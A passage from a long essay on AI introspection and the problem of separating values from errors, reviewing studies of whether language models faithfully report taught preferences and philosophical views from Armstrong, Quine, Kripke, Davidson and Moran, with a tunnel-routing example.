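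A second experiment supports this. Training all 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model had failed to make its reports faithful. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate, but when the researchers trained only later layers, faithfulness stayed around zero or fell below it.

The researchers then looked for grounding directly. For each of 32 new characters, they trained two small additions, one on top of the unfaithful copy and one on top of the faithful copy. They estimated how much each part of an addition contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They summarised the match between the two patterns as an *attribution similarity*, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both kinds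 of model. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring the effect on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. They seem to describe their preferences partly by using the same parts they use to choose.

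The comparison has a weakness, because all the faithful models were built on one saved copy and all the unfaithful ones on the other, and the two copies may differ in ways unrelated to self-report. Comparing characters within the earlier copy avoids this problem, and there the correlation between attribution similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375). The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method can't show whether a particular model's report is faithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its own preferences correctly by some unrelated means.

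Ordinary training can teach a model to report its internal states indirectly. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report how active a particular neuron was. The reports closely matched the neuron's natural activity. But when the researchers overwrote that activity, the reports often didn't reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the activity from other signals that usually accompany it. Training the models on overwritten values as well removed most of the problem. A model that knew its preferences in this indirect way could pass tests of accuracy and still describe its old preferences after they had changed.

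### Reports that need no inside knowledge

Other apparent successes at introspection have simpler explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its internal activity. In one experiment on conflicting beliefs, the model had learned that the capital of France is Paris, was told in a prompt that it was Rome, and had to rate the strength of each belief using one of three grades. Singh and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the same task, whose only input was the initial encoding of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any processing by the model.

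On the strength of the original belief, the classifier scored 50% against Llama 3 70B's 46%, and 57% against Gemma 3 27B's 48%. The comparison was uneven, because the classifier could learn from several hundred examples and the models had seen only 30. Still, it shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the question alone, perhaps because familiar names go with firmer beliefs. In another experiment of this type, Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the most common answer.

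This criticism does not apply to the preference studies. Their weights are random, so a model cannot infer them from the question, and Singh and colleagues credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls. But Singh and colleagues' definition of introspection requires more than inside information. A model must also represent its own state *as* a state of itself, as some computer programs can obtain descriptions of their own variables as well as use them. An accurate report does not show that a model does this, because a simple causal link between the state and the words would produce the same report.

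A language model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. This randomness is noise in the model's choices, so it is part of the planner. Aoki and colleagues describe work by Song, Lederman and others on a model that seemed able to tell whether its temperature was high or low. But when the model was told to write a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and after a "factual" sentence it usually reported a low one. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

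Other research tests whether models notice changes made to their internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added patterns representing particular concepts to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Because the researcher controls the pattern, the correct answers are evidence that a model's report depends on an internal state, though Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

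Models can detect a disturbance more easily than they can identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer altered, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activity unaltered and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The models that were good at detecting injections often reported one in these trials too, which suggests that they detect something unusual without being able to identify its source.

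This would be little help to an agent that wants to sort its values from its errors. The traveller in the tunnel example might notice something pushing it towards the detour, but it needs to know whether the push comes from a dislike or a misjudgement. If it has always avoided tunnels, it may have nothing unusual to notice.

### What the scoring takes for granted

The preference studies remain the best evidence that a model can report what drives its choices. Their answer key, however, comes from a statistical model of the chooser. Plunkett and colleagues and Atkinson and colleagues both use logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

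P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅,

where each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, scaled by the attribute's range, and each w is a weight. The formula assumes that the attributes contribute separately and in straight lines. It also builds in noisy rationality, the normative assumption that mistakes are random slips.

Linear regression can make a true report look false. Suppose a model playing a hotel guest chooses medium-sized rooms over both small and large ones. It will sometimes choose the larger of two rooms and sometimes the smaller, so the regression will give room size a weight near zero. If the model reports that size matters a great deal to its choices, the scoring will count the report as an error. Atkinson and colleagues guard against this by teaching linear preferences and, in the attribution experiment, keeping only models whose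 choices closely follow the taught weights.

No such precaution deals with the direction of the weights. The program that generated the training examples gave each option a weighted total and chose the higher one. If it had used the opposite weights, −p, and chosen the lower total, it would have picked the same option every time. The training file, the trained model and everything the model reported would have been identical. But the answer key would have had the opposite signs, and the model that scored 0.83 for faithfulness would have scored −0.83. Atkinson and colleagues found that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had clearly negative faithfulness, which they can't fully explain. With the reversed key, those would be the models that described themselves correctly.

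Nobody would seriously use the reversed key, but it is another version of the twin with the opposite values, and it passes the test even when the experimenters themselves taught the preferences.

The more practical problem is that a weight can come from a value or from a mistake. Say that Gregor Samsa's weight on noise is −40. He may dislike noise, or he may care only about buying a machine that lasts and falsely believe that noisy machines break down sooner. In both studies, the model has to report how heavily it weighted each attribute, and −40 is the right answer in either case. Plunkett and colleagues build on an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues that has the same problem. Models that had learned to make risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking, but that description fits both an agent that enjoys gambling and one that underestimates its chances of losing.

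A grounded report can still fail to separate values from errors. If a false belief about breakdowns produces both Gregor's choices and his report of −40, the report is faithful and fully grounded. An investigator who found the parts of the network responsible for both would still have to decide whether those parts encoded a taste or a belief. An agent reading its own code faces the same problem of labels.

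The studies therefore show that some models can report a quantity from a decomposition the experimenters chose. If the weights in that decomposition do represent values, a reliable report could reveal the model's values in areas where nobody has recorded its choices. But the studies don't test whether a model can tell which decomposition is right.

### A test with two models

A suitable test would need two models that make the same choices for different reasons. The tunnel example provides a pair. Both models would take the tunnel when 38 + cq is less than t, where q is the risk of closure, c is the delay that a closure causes and t is the length of the detour. One would do so because of a taught value and the other because of a taught false belief:

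| | Taught a value | Taught a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Travel records it reads | an open tunnel takes 20 minutes | an open tunnel takes 38 minutes |
| Practice choices, with both journey times given | takes the tunnel only if it saves more than 18 minutes | takes the quicker route |
| Choice at the junction, with only q, c and t given | tunnel if 38 + cq < t | tunnel if 38 + cq < t |
| Correct explanation of its reluctance | it dislikes the tunnel | it thinks the tunnel is slow |

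The researchers would first check that the two models make the same choice at the junction on thousands of trips that neither saw in training. They would then ask each model, in a new conversation, whether it avoids the tunnel because of the journey time or because it dislikes the tunnel. The training should contain no explanations of this kind. To stop the models from guessing, the study would need many such pairs of models, some with bridges or ferries, some with a liking instead of a dislike, and some with a mistaken journey time that is too short. The original model, before any of this training, should do no better than chance on the same questions.

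An observer who saw only the choices at the junction could do no better than chance either, since the records would be the same. But the models can't have identical policies everywhere, because what a model says is part of its policy, and identical policies would produce the same explanation. An observer who knew where to look could use the difference. For example, the observer could ask each model how long the open tunnel takes. If one answered 38 minutes, the observer would attribute its choice to the false belief, and the model might reach its own explanation in the same way.

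To separate inference from inside knowledge, the study could include some models that have read the false records but don't use them. Such a model would answer "38 minutes" when asked about the journey time, but would avoid the tunnel only because it had learned to dislike it from practice choices. Researchers could try to identify these models by changing the stored journey time to 20 minutes, as Tang and colleagues changed the activity of neurons. If the choices stayed the same, the false belief wasn't responsible for them. An outsider who relied on the model's answer about the journey time would wrongly blame the false belief, so a model that explained its choices correctly would have better access to the source of its reluctance than that outsider. In a model that does use the stored time, changing it should alter the explanation as well as the route. If only the route changed, the explanation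 would be ungrounded.

The models might well fail. Both models in a pair might report that they dislike tunnels, because people often say so, or they might give whichever reason the question made more prominent. That would suggest that models can report how much something counts in their choices, but not why.

Success would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge than any of the present studies offers, but it would still depend on the researchers being right about what each model had learned. They assume that the practice choices taught the first model to dislike tunnels. The choices might instead have taught it a habit of adding 18 minutes to every tunnel journey, just as the agents in CoinRun learned something other than what their trainers rewarded. To check, the researchers could tell both models that an open tunnel takes 20 minutes. If the second model changed its route and the first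 did not, most people would accept that only the second had been mistaken. That conclusion assumes that correct information removes errors and leaves values alone, which is more plausible than assuming from the start that every weight is a value. But a habit that survived correction would be misclassified as a value.

An outsider could run the same check without asking either model to explain itself, but only if they already suspected that the belief about journey time was wrong. Usually an agent has thousands of beliefs that might be at fault. If a model could correctly report "I avoid it because I think it takes 38 minutes", the outsider would know which belief to check.

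## Whether there is a fact about one's own values

The test with two models assumes that each model's reluctance has a correct explanation, because the researchers taught one model a dislike and the other a false belief. Nobody taught Maya to value fitness or sleep in this way. Perhaps she values one more than the other and needs only better evidence to find out which. But perhaps nothing about her makes either account correct. In that case, neither regret nor introspection nor a complete map of her brain could give her the answer.

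### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, denies that there is a fact about what an agent values. He holds that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation of A that someone adopts for some purpose. People interpret one another in much the same way without trying, so the interpretation feels like a fact about the world.

He is adapting an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take Dennett's *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone who knows nothing about the circuits of the program AlphaZero can still expect to lose to it at Go, because it plays to win and plays well. The predictions also test the interpretation, and if they fail, the interpreter should attribute different beliefs or desires.

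Armstrong's *preference stance* treats an agent as having preferences that it may pursue badly, and is meant to identify those preferences so that someone can satisfy them. Dennett's test can't identify Maya's preferences, because both plausible accounts of her make the same predictions. A friend can use either account to predict when she will get up, but has to choose between them to help her.

The purpose of the preference stance can't guide this choice. We can tell which of two interpretations predicts better by waiting to see what happens, but we would already have to know Maya's preferences to tell which one better satisfies them. Armstrong therefore relies on people's shared instinct for reading minds to favour one interpretation.

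Armstrong writes that a superintelligent AI with perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that humans are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong". It follows, oddly, that Maya would not be wrong to conclude the same about herself. She would decide that she wants to set the alarm every evening and wants to ignore it every morning, and that she has nothing to correct. Most people in her position would feel that this missed something. Armstrong can explain that feeling by saying that her instincts favour a different interpretation, but on his view the feeling doesn't show that the first one is false.

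If Armstrong is right, an agent can't use evidence from the inside to discover what it really values, because there is nothing to discover. The tunnel agent's discomfort can't show whether it really values staying out of tunnels, and is only one more thing to take into account when interpreting the agent. But in the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong says that people can use empathy and self-reflection to define their preferences "to some extent". This would give an agent a say in what it values that no observer has, though it wouldn't make the agent better than an observer at detecting its values.

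### Veedrac's objection

Armstrong wrote the essay in answer to a commenter, Veedrac. Veedrac accepted that simplicity cannot separate a pair (p, R) from its sign-flipped twin (−p, −R), but pointed out that these are mathematical functions, while people are physical. Someone who competently pursues good outcomes is physically different from someone who pursues bad outcomes and reliably gets the opposite. The theorem does not show that the second person would be as simple as the first.

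One machine could work out how good each option is and take the option with the highest number, while another works out how bad each option is and takes the lowest. An engineer with both circuit diagrams could see that the machines are physically different, but that difference alone would not show which is which. The engineer would still have to assume that the first machine's number measures goodness and not badness, just as someone who edits a reward table must.

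Veedrac thinks that feelings supply the missing label, because we know that suffering is bad and happiness is good. Veedrac also compares preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can run in either direction, and Anders Celsius originally put water's boiling point at 0 and its freezing point at 100. Someone who saw only the numbers wouldn't know whether to raise or lower them to warm a room, but some rooms would still be warmer than others. On this view, choosing between R and −R is a choice about how to write the model down, and the fact that both are possible doesn't show that preferences are subjective.

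This is a good answer to the twin. An assistant that knew the scale was reversed would make −R as low as possible, and so would act exactly like an assistant maximising R. But moving between Maya's two plausible splits, from "Maya values fitness" to "Maya values sleep", changes which morning is better for her, whereas converting from Celsius's old scale to the modern one never changes which of two rooms is warmer. Her feelings don't settle which split is right, since staying in bed feels good at six and having got up would feel good at nine.

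Armstrong said that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific set of preferences to us, and that preferences in a subjective sense are enough for his purposes. Veedrac asked whether even a superintelligent observer who fully understood consciousness would find no particular preferences in us. Veedrac thinks it would find that people objectively like some things more than others, because liking is an emotional state that they are really in.

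Veedrac seems to be right about simple likes and dislikes. If an observer claimed to understand someone's pain completely but thought that whether she minded it was a matter of interpretation, we would suspect that it had not understood the pain. But a real dislike does not settle what a person values, since someone can be afraid of flying and still want to be rid of the fear. There could be facts about an agent's feelings but none about which of them its values should include.

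Another argument for real preferences is evolutionary. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues that there is an evolutionary reason for animals to have internal states that represent the expected value of a situation or an action. If the tunnel agent has such states, what they represent is a fact about the agent, whatever stance anybody takes. However, expected value depends on what an animal expects as well as on what it likes. Suppose a state represents the trip through the tunnel, at a closure risk of 0.1, as equivalent to 42 minutes. Both split A, on which the agent dislikes tunnels, and split B, on which it overestimates the risk, give that total. To tell the two splits apart, the agent would need another state that represented how bad the tunnel is in itself.

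These arguments don't refute the stance view, but they show that it is a stronger claim than the theorem. The theorem is consistent with several accounts of Maya, and one of them could still be true because of something the theorem leaves out, such as what she feels.

### Translation begins at home

Philosophers of language have argued for decades about whether a similar step is legitimate. W. V. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language is entirely unknown. They say yes when asked "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is in view, so the translator writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" would fit every occasion too, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one.

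As Hossein Khani explains in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, Quine believed that incompatible translations would always fit everything the speakers were disposed to say. The linguist Noam Chomsky saw nothing special in this, since theories in physics also go beyond their evidence. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because even all the physical facts would not make one translation correct and its rivals wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is like the part Chomsky granted, because it shows that one kind of evidence leaves several accounts open. Armstrong's stance view is like Quine's further claim that there is no fact to be right about.

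Quine applied the indeterminacy of translation to the translator's own language too, writing that "radical translation begins at home". An English speaker with two rival manuals for an unknown language could use one to translate "rabbit" into "gavagai" and the other to translate "gavagai" back into "undetached rabbit part". Her own words would then be as indeterminate as those of the unknown language, and the fact that she speaks English would not settle what they mean.

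John Searle thought this conclusion was absurd. His *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) begins with Quine's behaviourist assumption that meaning is only a matter of which sounds people are disposed to make in response to which stimuli. If the argument from that assumption is valid, there is no difference for Searle himself between meaning a rabbit and meaning a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. But he knows from his own case that there is a difference, so he concludes that the assumption is false. *Objections to Quine* (2017), a lecture handout on the essay, adds that nobody could follow Quine's argument without already grasping the difference between the two translations.

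Hossein Khani replies that Searle has not answered Quine on Quine's own terms. If speakers know a determinate meaning that their behaviour doesn't reveal, then translators merely lack evidence for it, which is the view Chomsky mistakenly attributed to Quine. Quine can accept that people use their own language without hesitation, or in his words, take it "at face value". He denies only that their words have a uniquely correct meaning. This reply shows that Quine's position is consistent, but it gives people like Searle, who are surer of what they mean than of behaviourism, no reason to adopt it.

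Part of Searle's argument also applies to values. The tunnel agent understands the difference between disliking tunnels and overestimating a risk, and could not follow the theorem if it didn't. If someone told it that the two were the same because they led to the same choices, it could reasonably reply that this left something out. The argument therefore counts against treating behaviour as the only source of facts about values.

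Searle also relies on knowing which of the two things he means, and here the analogy fails. English speakers don't wonder whether "rabbit" is their word for a rabbit part, but they do wonder whether they want a promotion or only think they should want it. Maya can't say which account of herself is true, even though she understands both. She lacks the certainty that makes Searle's argument persuasive, so at most it gives her reason to think that there is a fact, and she can't use it to find out what that fact is.

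The choice also matters more for values than for translation. Quine could leave the choice between manuals to convenience, because people can talk smoothly whichever one they use. But convenience can't settle which account of Maya her friend should accept, because the two accounts call for different help.

### A sceptic who may look inside

Quine's critics could blame his conclusion on his refusal to consider what happens inside the mind. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a doubt that remains even if we do consider it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented the doubt as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, so philosophers usually attribute it to a half-fictional "Kripkenstein".

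Verheggen sets out the standard example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. A woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both addition and quus, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5.

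Kripke lets her search her whole mind for something that would prove the sceptic wrong. She may remember the instructions she learned for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of those instructions too. She may have a certain feeling when she thinks of "plus", but a feeling doesn't determine the answer to a sum she has never considered. She also can't just say that she means whatever function her answers follow, because she is disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she always forgets to carry, and so answers 115 to 68 + 57. We would say that she means addition and does it badly, but she might instead mean a function that leaves out the carrying and calculate it correctly, so we can't call 115 a mistake unless we already know what she means.

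This is very close to the problem of separating values from errors. What the woman means corresponds to the reward function, her way of calculating to the planner, and her answers to the policy. The account on which she never makes a mistake resembles the greedy decomposition, which explains everything Maya does by saying she wants to do it. The example also shows that looking inside may not help, because instructions and feelings need interpreting, as the number 18 did when the tunnel agent found it in its own code.

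But Kripke's doubt applies to every word, including "risk" and "tunnel". If it proves that there are no facts about values, it also proves that nobody has ever meant addition by "plus", which few people accept. Someone who thinks Kripke must have gone wrong somewhere, even if nobody has found where, can't use his argument to doubt values in particular.

Kripke's response would not transfer well to values either. He gave up looking for a fact about the individual and turned to the community. People treat someone as meaning addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct a pupil who answers 5. This standard suits addition because the pupil is supposed to be doing the same thing as everyone else. Maya's values don't have to match her neighbours', so if the whole street gets up at six, it doesn't follow that she is making a mistake by sleeping until nine.

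### Authority without inner sight

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted Quine's indeterminacy but still believed that people speak with special authority about their own minds. In "First Person Authority", he asks why we presume that a person is right when she sincerely says "I believe Wagner died happy", but don't presume that others are right when they say the same of her. He thinks appealing to a special way of seeing into one's own mind doesn't help, because we would then have to explain why people see better there than elsewhere.

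Davidson's explanation starts with a speaker and a listener who both know that she holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" to be true, and that she knows what she means by it. It follows that she knows what she believes, but not that the listener does, because the listener has to work out from evidence what her words mean and she doesn't. If someone asks when her sentence is true, she can do no better than reply that it is true if and only if Wagner died happy. She can occasionally be wrong about her own words. But nobody could interpret her if she didn't use them consistently, so anyone who interprets her has to presume that she generally knows what she means.

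This presumption counts against any account on which an agent is entirely mistaken about itself. It helps less with a single doubtful habit, because an agent that is generally right about itself can still be wrong about that habit.

Davidson also limits this authority. A woman who turns a key to lock a door has direct authority about wanting to lock it and believing that the key will do so, but less direct authority about whether this desire and belief caused her to turn the key. Similarly, the tunnel agent may have authority about its present dislike of tunnels, but less about whether that dislike caused its detours, and it needs to know this to choose between splits A and B.

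Davidson did not think that indeterminacy makes beliefs and desires any less real. He compared it to weight, which is just as real whether we record it in pounds or in kilograms. Dennett also accepts the indeterminacy, but concludes that it makes mental states somewhat less real. Davidson's comparison is convincing when one description converts into the other, as when someone multiplies every reward by ten. But a dislike worth 18 minutes can't be converted into an exaggerated risk without changing the agent's values. If splits A and B were equally good descriptions of the agent, the total reluctance they both describe would be real, but there would be no fact about how much of it was a value.

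### Verdicts that help make themselves true

The agent might also settle the matter by making up its mind. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of questions about one's own mind. A person answers a *theoretical* question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something already there, and a *deliberative* question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding.

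Questions about belief are often deliberative too. When a person is asked whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky. Moran calls this *transparency*, because the person treats the question about her belief as a question about the weather. He calls such an answer an *avowal*. She needs evidence about the weather to give it, but none about herself. If her reasons determine what she believes, the answer also correctly states her belief.

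The tunnel agent can ask deliberatively whether staying out of the tunnel is worth 18 minutes. Suppose it concludes that the noise and lack of a view don't justify a detour, since the tunnel is as safe as the open road. The agent has then taken a position rather than detected an error in its earlier choices, and any later reluctance to use the tunnel will count as a mistake by its own standard. A second agent with the same history might decide that noise is a good enough reason for the detour, which would make its willingness to spend the 18 minutes part of its values.

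Moran says merely interpreting one's state of mind does not have this effect. The tunnel agent would not change its values by accepting a psychologist's theory that it was never really afraid of tunnels. To change them, it would have to commit to an answer about the tunnel.

Victoria McGeer defends a similar view, which she calls the agency model. She argues that people have authority about their own minds because they can shape what they think and want, not because they detect it accurately. She compares this to a maker's knowledge of what she makes. If someone says that she intends to give up smoking, a friend who replies "No, you don't" is both disputing her report and refusing to treat her as someone who can decide.

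On this view, an agent does have the authority to decide, and that authority doesn't depend on evidence about the agent. Even a friend who can predict the decision perfectly can't make it for the agent.

But the authority covers the future better than the past. Whether the agent's detours last year came from a dislike or a misjudgement is a theoretical question, which the agent can't answer by making a decision today. If split A was true until this morning, the agent changes its values when it disowns its reluctance and does not correct an old error.

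### Where the authority runs out

In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran says that first-person authority exists only to the extent that a person's reasons determine her attitudes, and he calls this capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect". Jane Heal had objected that factors beyond our control largely form our minds. Moran agrees that most beliefs don't come from deliberation, and insists only that people sometimes reach a conclusion by weighing reasons.

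Values may respond to reasons even less often than beliefs do. A man who can't stand the taste of coriander won't change his mind after hearing the case for it. He has no reasons for his dislike, but it would be strange to call it a mistake just because of that. If the tunnel agent's dislike is like this, deliberation is the wrong way to find out about it.

Another difficulty is that some verdicts never change what a person does. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and is then drawn back to the table. Realistically, the gambler should expect to break his resolution. But if he simply predicts that he will gamble, he is avoiding a decision that is his to make. Maya has the same problem, because she has slept in every morning after deciding the evening before that doing so is a mistake.

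Maya's verdict can count even if she never manages to stop the habit, as long as it has some smaller effect. If people could disown only the habits they stopped, every habit that survived would be one of their values, and nobody could have a lasting weakness. Maya might move the alarm across the room, try something else when that fails, and apologise for being late. Her verdict would then guide much of her day, though not what she does at six. If she did none of this and had forgotten the verdict by breakfast, it would be hard to see how it was more than talk. Many people are somewhere in between, and Moran's view doesn't specify how much effect is enough.

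A person can also take responsibility for an attitude that she can't reason away. Moran's example is a phobia, which someone may try to control much as she might help another person with one. If the tunnel agent remained afraid after deciding that tunnels were harmless, it could take a course or ask someone else to drive. It could still say with authority that it did not endorse the fear. But it would have to study the evidence, like anyone else, to learn how strong the fear was or what triggered it.

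Conflicting verdicts, such as Maya's regrets at six and at nine, are a bigger problem for this view than for the view that people detect their values. If she is detecting her values, at least one of the two judgements may be wrong. If each judgement makes itself true, her values change between six and nine, and she is right both times. A salesman who talked her into a new opinion of herself would then have changed her values, but we would like to be able to say that he misled her about them.

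To avoid this, we could let one verdict overrule another. Perhaps the verdict Maya reaches when she is rested and remembers how she feels at both hours should count. That seems sensible, but it is a normative assumption, and at six o'clock she might reject it because she thinks being rested makes her forget how much sleep matters.

People can also abuse the authority. A man who often insults his friends might disown each insult as a lapse and treat his occasional kindnesses as his real character. Moran, following Sartre, describes *bad faith* as moving between the two points of view on oneself to escape the demands of both. The man predicts that he will go on being rude, as though he couldn't control his temper, and then treats his sincere disapproval of his rudeness as proof that he is kind. His friends can fairly ask whether he judges his good deeds by the same standard, and whether he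 has ever tried to stop insulting them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when an agent's verdict is consistent and guides its conduct. The tunnel agent's policy includes both what it would conclude after deliberating and how it would drive afterwards. We can still split that policy into values and errors so that the agent values the detour as much as ever but fails to pursue it after deliberating. Rejecting this split requires assuming that sincere deliberation helps settle what an agent values. The assumption is attractive, but an observer who accepted it and knew the complete policy could also look up the agent's verdict, and whether its conduct would follow, before the agent had begun to think about tunnels.

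## Using a self-model to interpret others

An agent that has divided its own policy into values and errors, rightly or wrongly, can use that division to interpret others. People seem to do this constantly. We watch a man on a tightrope, imagine ourselves up there, and conclude that he is frightened. *Simulation theory* holds that we generally understand others by using our own minds to simulate theirs. According to *Artificial Empathy* (2026), a proposal for detecting agents and reconstructing their policies, Robert Gordon introduced the idea in 1986. The discovery of mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches the same act, made the theory more plausible.

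As an inference, the procedure has three steps. The agent starts with the pair (p, R) by which it explains its own policy, and keeps only the planner p. It then assumes that the other person has the same planner. Finally, it looks for a reward function R′ that would make this planner produce the other person's policy π′, so that p(R′) = π′. In Bayesian terms,

P(R′ | π′, p) ∝ P(π′ | p, R′) × P(R′).

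Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had to compare pairs of planner and reward function, and the first factor was 1 for every pair that yielded the policy. With the planner p fixed, this factor is 1 for any reward function from which p produces the policy and 0 for any other, so behaviour can rule out values. How much it rules out depends on p: nothing if p is the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy for any reward function. If p is the greedy planner, behaviour rules out every reward function that ranks another action above the one the person takes.

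This progress depends on two premises: that the agent has split its own policy correctly, so that p is its planner, and that the other person has the same planner. Neither premise follows from anyone's behaviour.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how much the choice of planner matters. Its program considers a family of planners, including some with false beliefs and some that give too much weight to immediate pleasures. In one test, a person eats at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on a third. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because she may have given in to temptation on the other two outings. A program that makes no allowance for temptation infers from the same outings that she prefers doughnuts.

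### Three helpers at the tunnel

Suppose the tunnel agent is asked to help another traveller who follows the same rule as the agent, taking the tunnel exactly when 38 + 40q is less than t. The agent has watched her long enough to know this. One morning the detour takes 35 minutes and the sign shows a closure risk of 0.05. Her rule gives 38 + 2 = 40 for the tunnel, which is more than 35, so she sets off on the detour. The agent has to decide whether to redirect her.

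A helper that explains itself by split A has a planner that reads signs correctly. That planner produces her rule only if she dislikes tunnels as much as 18 minutes of travel. The tunnel would take her 22 minutes on average, so with the dislike added it is as bad for her as 40 minutes of travel, compared with 35 for the detour. The tunnel would be 5 minutes worse, so this helper leaves her alone.

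A helper that explains itself by split B has a planner that adds 0.45 to every risk. That planner already accounts for her rule, so the helper concludes that she doesn't dislike tunnels and is avoiding this one because she mistakenly expects it to take 20 + 40 × 0.5 = 40 minutes. The helper sends her through, expecting to save her 13 minutes.

A third helper accepts the split with the opposite values. It believes that it enjoys long journeys and tunnels but always picks the option it will enjoy less. It assumes that the traveller has the same perverse planner, so it concludes that she has the same tastes. It sends her through the tunnel too, because it expects her to get 40 minutes' worth of enjoyment there and only 35 on the detour. If there were a three-hour route with several tunnels, it would recommend that instead, because it looks for the trip the first helper would consider worst.

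| Helper's split | What it thinks she values | Tunnel | Detour | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | saving time and avoiding tunnels | costs 40 | costs 35 | leaves her alone |
| B | saving time | costs 22 | costs 35 | sends her through |
| A with the signs flipped | long journeys and tunnels | gives 40 | gives 35 | sends her through, or finds something worse |

All three helpers predict that she will take the detour if they leave her alone. They also agree about any other morning when a closure would cause a 40-minute delay and the risk is no higher than 0.55. None of them will discover from her route choices that it has misunderstood her.

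If split A is true of her, the second helper saves her 13 minutes but exposes her to something as bad as losing 18, so she ends up 5 minutes worse off. If split B is true, the first helper lets her waste 13 minutes. A helper that is unsure which split is true should therefore send her through unless it is more than 13/18 (about 72%) confident in split A. Her behaviour can't change that confidence, which has to come from what the helper believes about itself.

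The same mistake would affect how the helper treats people who behave differently from it. Consider a traveller who wants only to save time, reads signs correctly, and so takes the tunnel whenever 20 + 40q is less than t. A helper using split A correctly infers that she has no feelings about tunnels. A helper using split B assumes that she adds 0.45 to every risk, so it concludes from her choices that she likes tunnels as much as saving 18 minutes. If the detour takes 15 minutes and the risk is 0.05, it will send her through the tunnel, which takes 22 minutes on average, and she will lose an average of 7 minutes. For any traveller, the second helper infers 18 minutes less dislike of tunnels than the first does.

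A helper can also be right about itself and wrong about the traveller. Suppose the helper dislikes tunnels and the traveller misreads signs. Because they behave alike, the helper attributes its own dislike to her and lets her waste 13 minutes. Another helper might wrongly believe that it misreads signs and meet a traveller who really does. Its advice would then be good because its mistake about itself cancelled out its mistake in assuming that she behaves as it does for the same reason. Successful help is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

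### Systems that model others through themselves

Several AI systems interpret other agents by using a model of themselves. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play simple games in which neither player could see the other's goal. Each agent's neural network took in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and chose a move. To improve its guess, the agent ran the same network from the other player's position and adjusted the guessed goal to raise the probability the network gave to that player's last move.

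In one game, both players gained by collecting coins of either player's colour but lost by collecting a third colour. Agents that used themselves as models of their partner learned to collect more coins of the partner's colour than of the third. Agents that did not explicitly estimate their partner's goal did not learn this, even though two versions of them could predict the partner's next move about half the time. Across three types of game, the agents that used themselves as models worked out the other player's goal, and kept to the right answer until the end, in roughly 60% to 80% of the games they played.

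This is the procedure described above, with the network as the planner and the goal as the reward function. But the agents never had to separate planner from goal themselves, because the researchers gave the network its goal as a separate input. The game rewarded the network for pursuing that goal, and the researchers changed the goal from game to game, so the network learned to pursue many goals.

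The second premise also needed some care, because in a game where one player had to hold a door open for the other, an agent could use itself as a model of the other player only after learning both roles. Raileanu and colleagues leave for future work the case where the other player isn't "just like the self".

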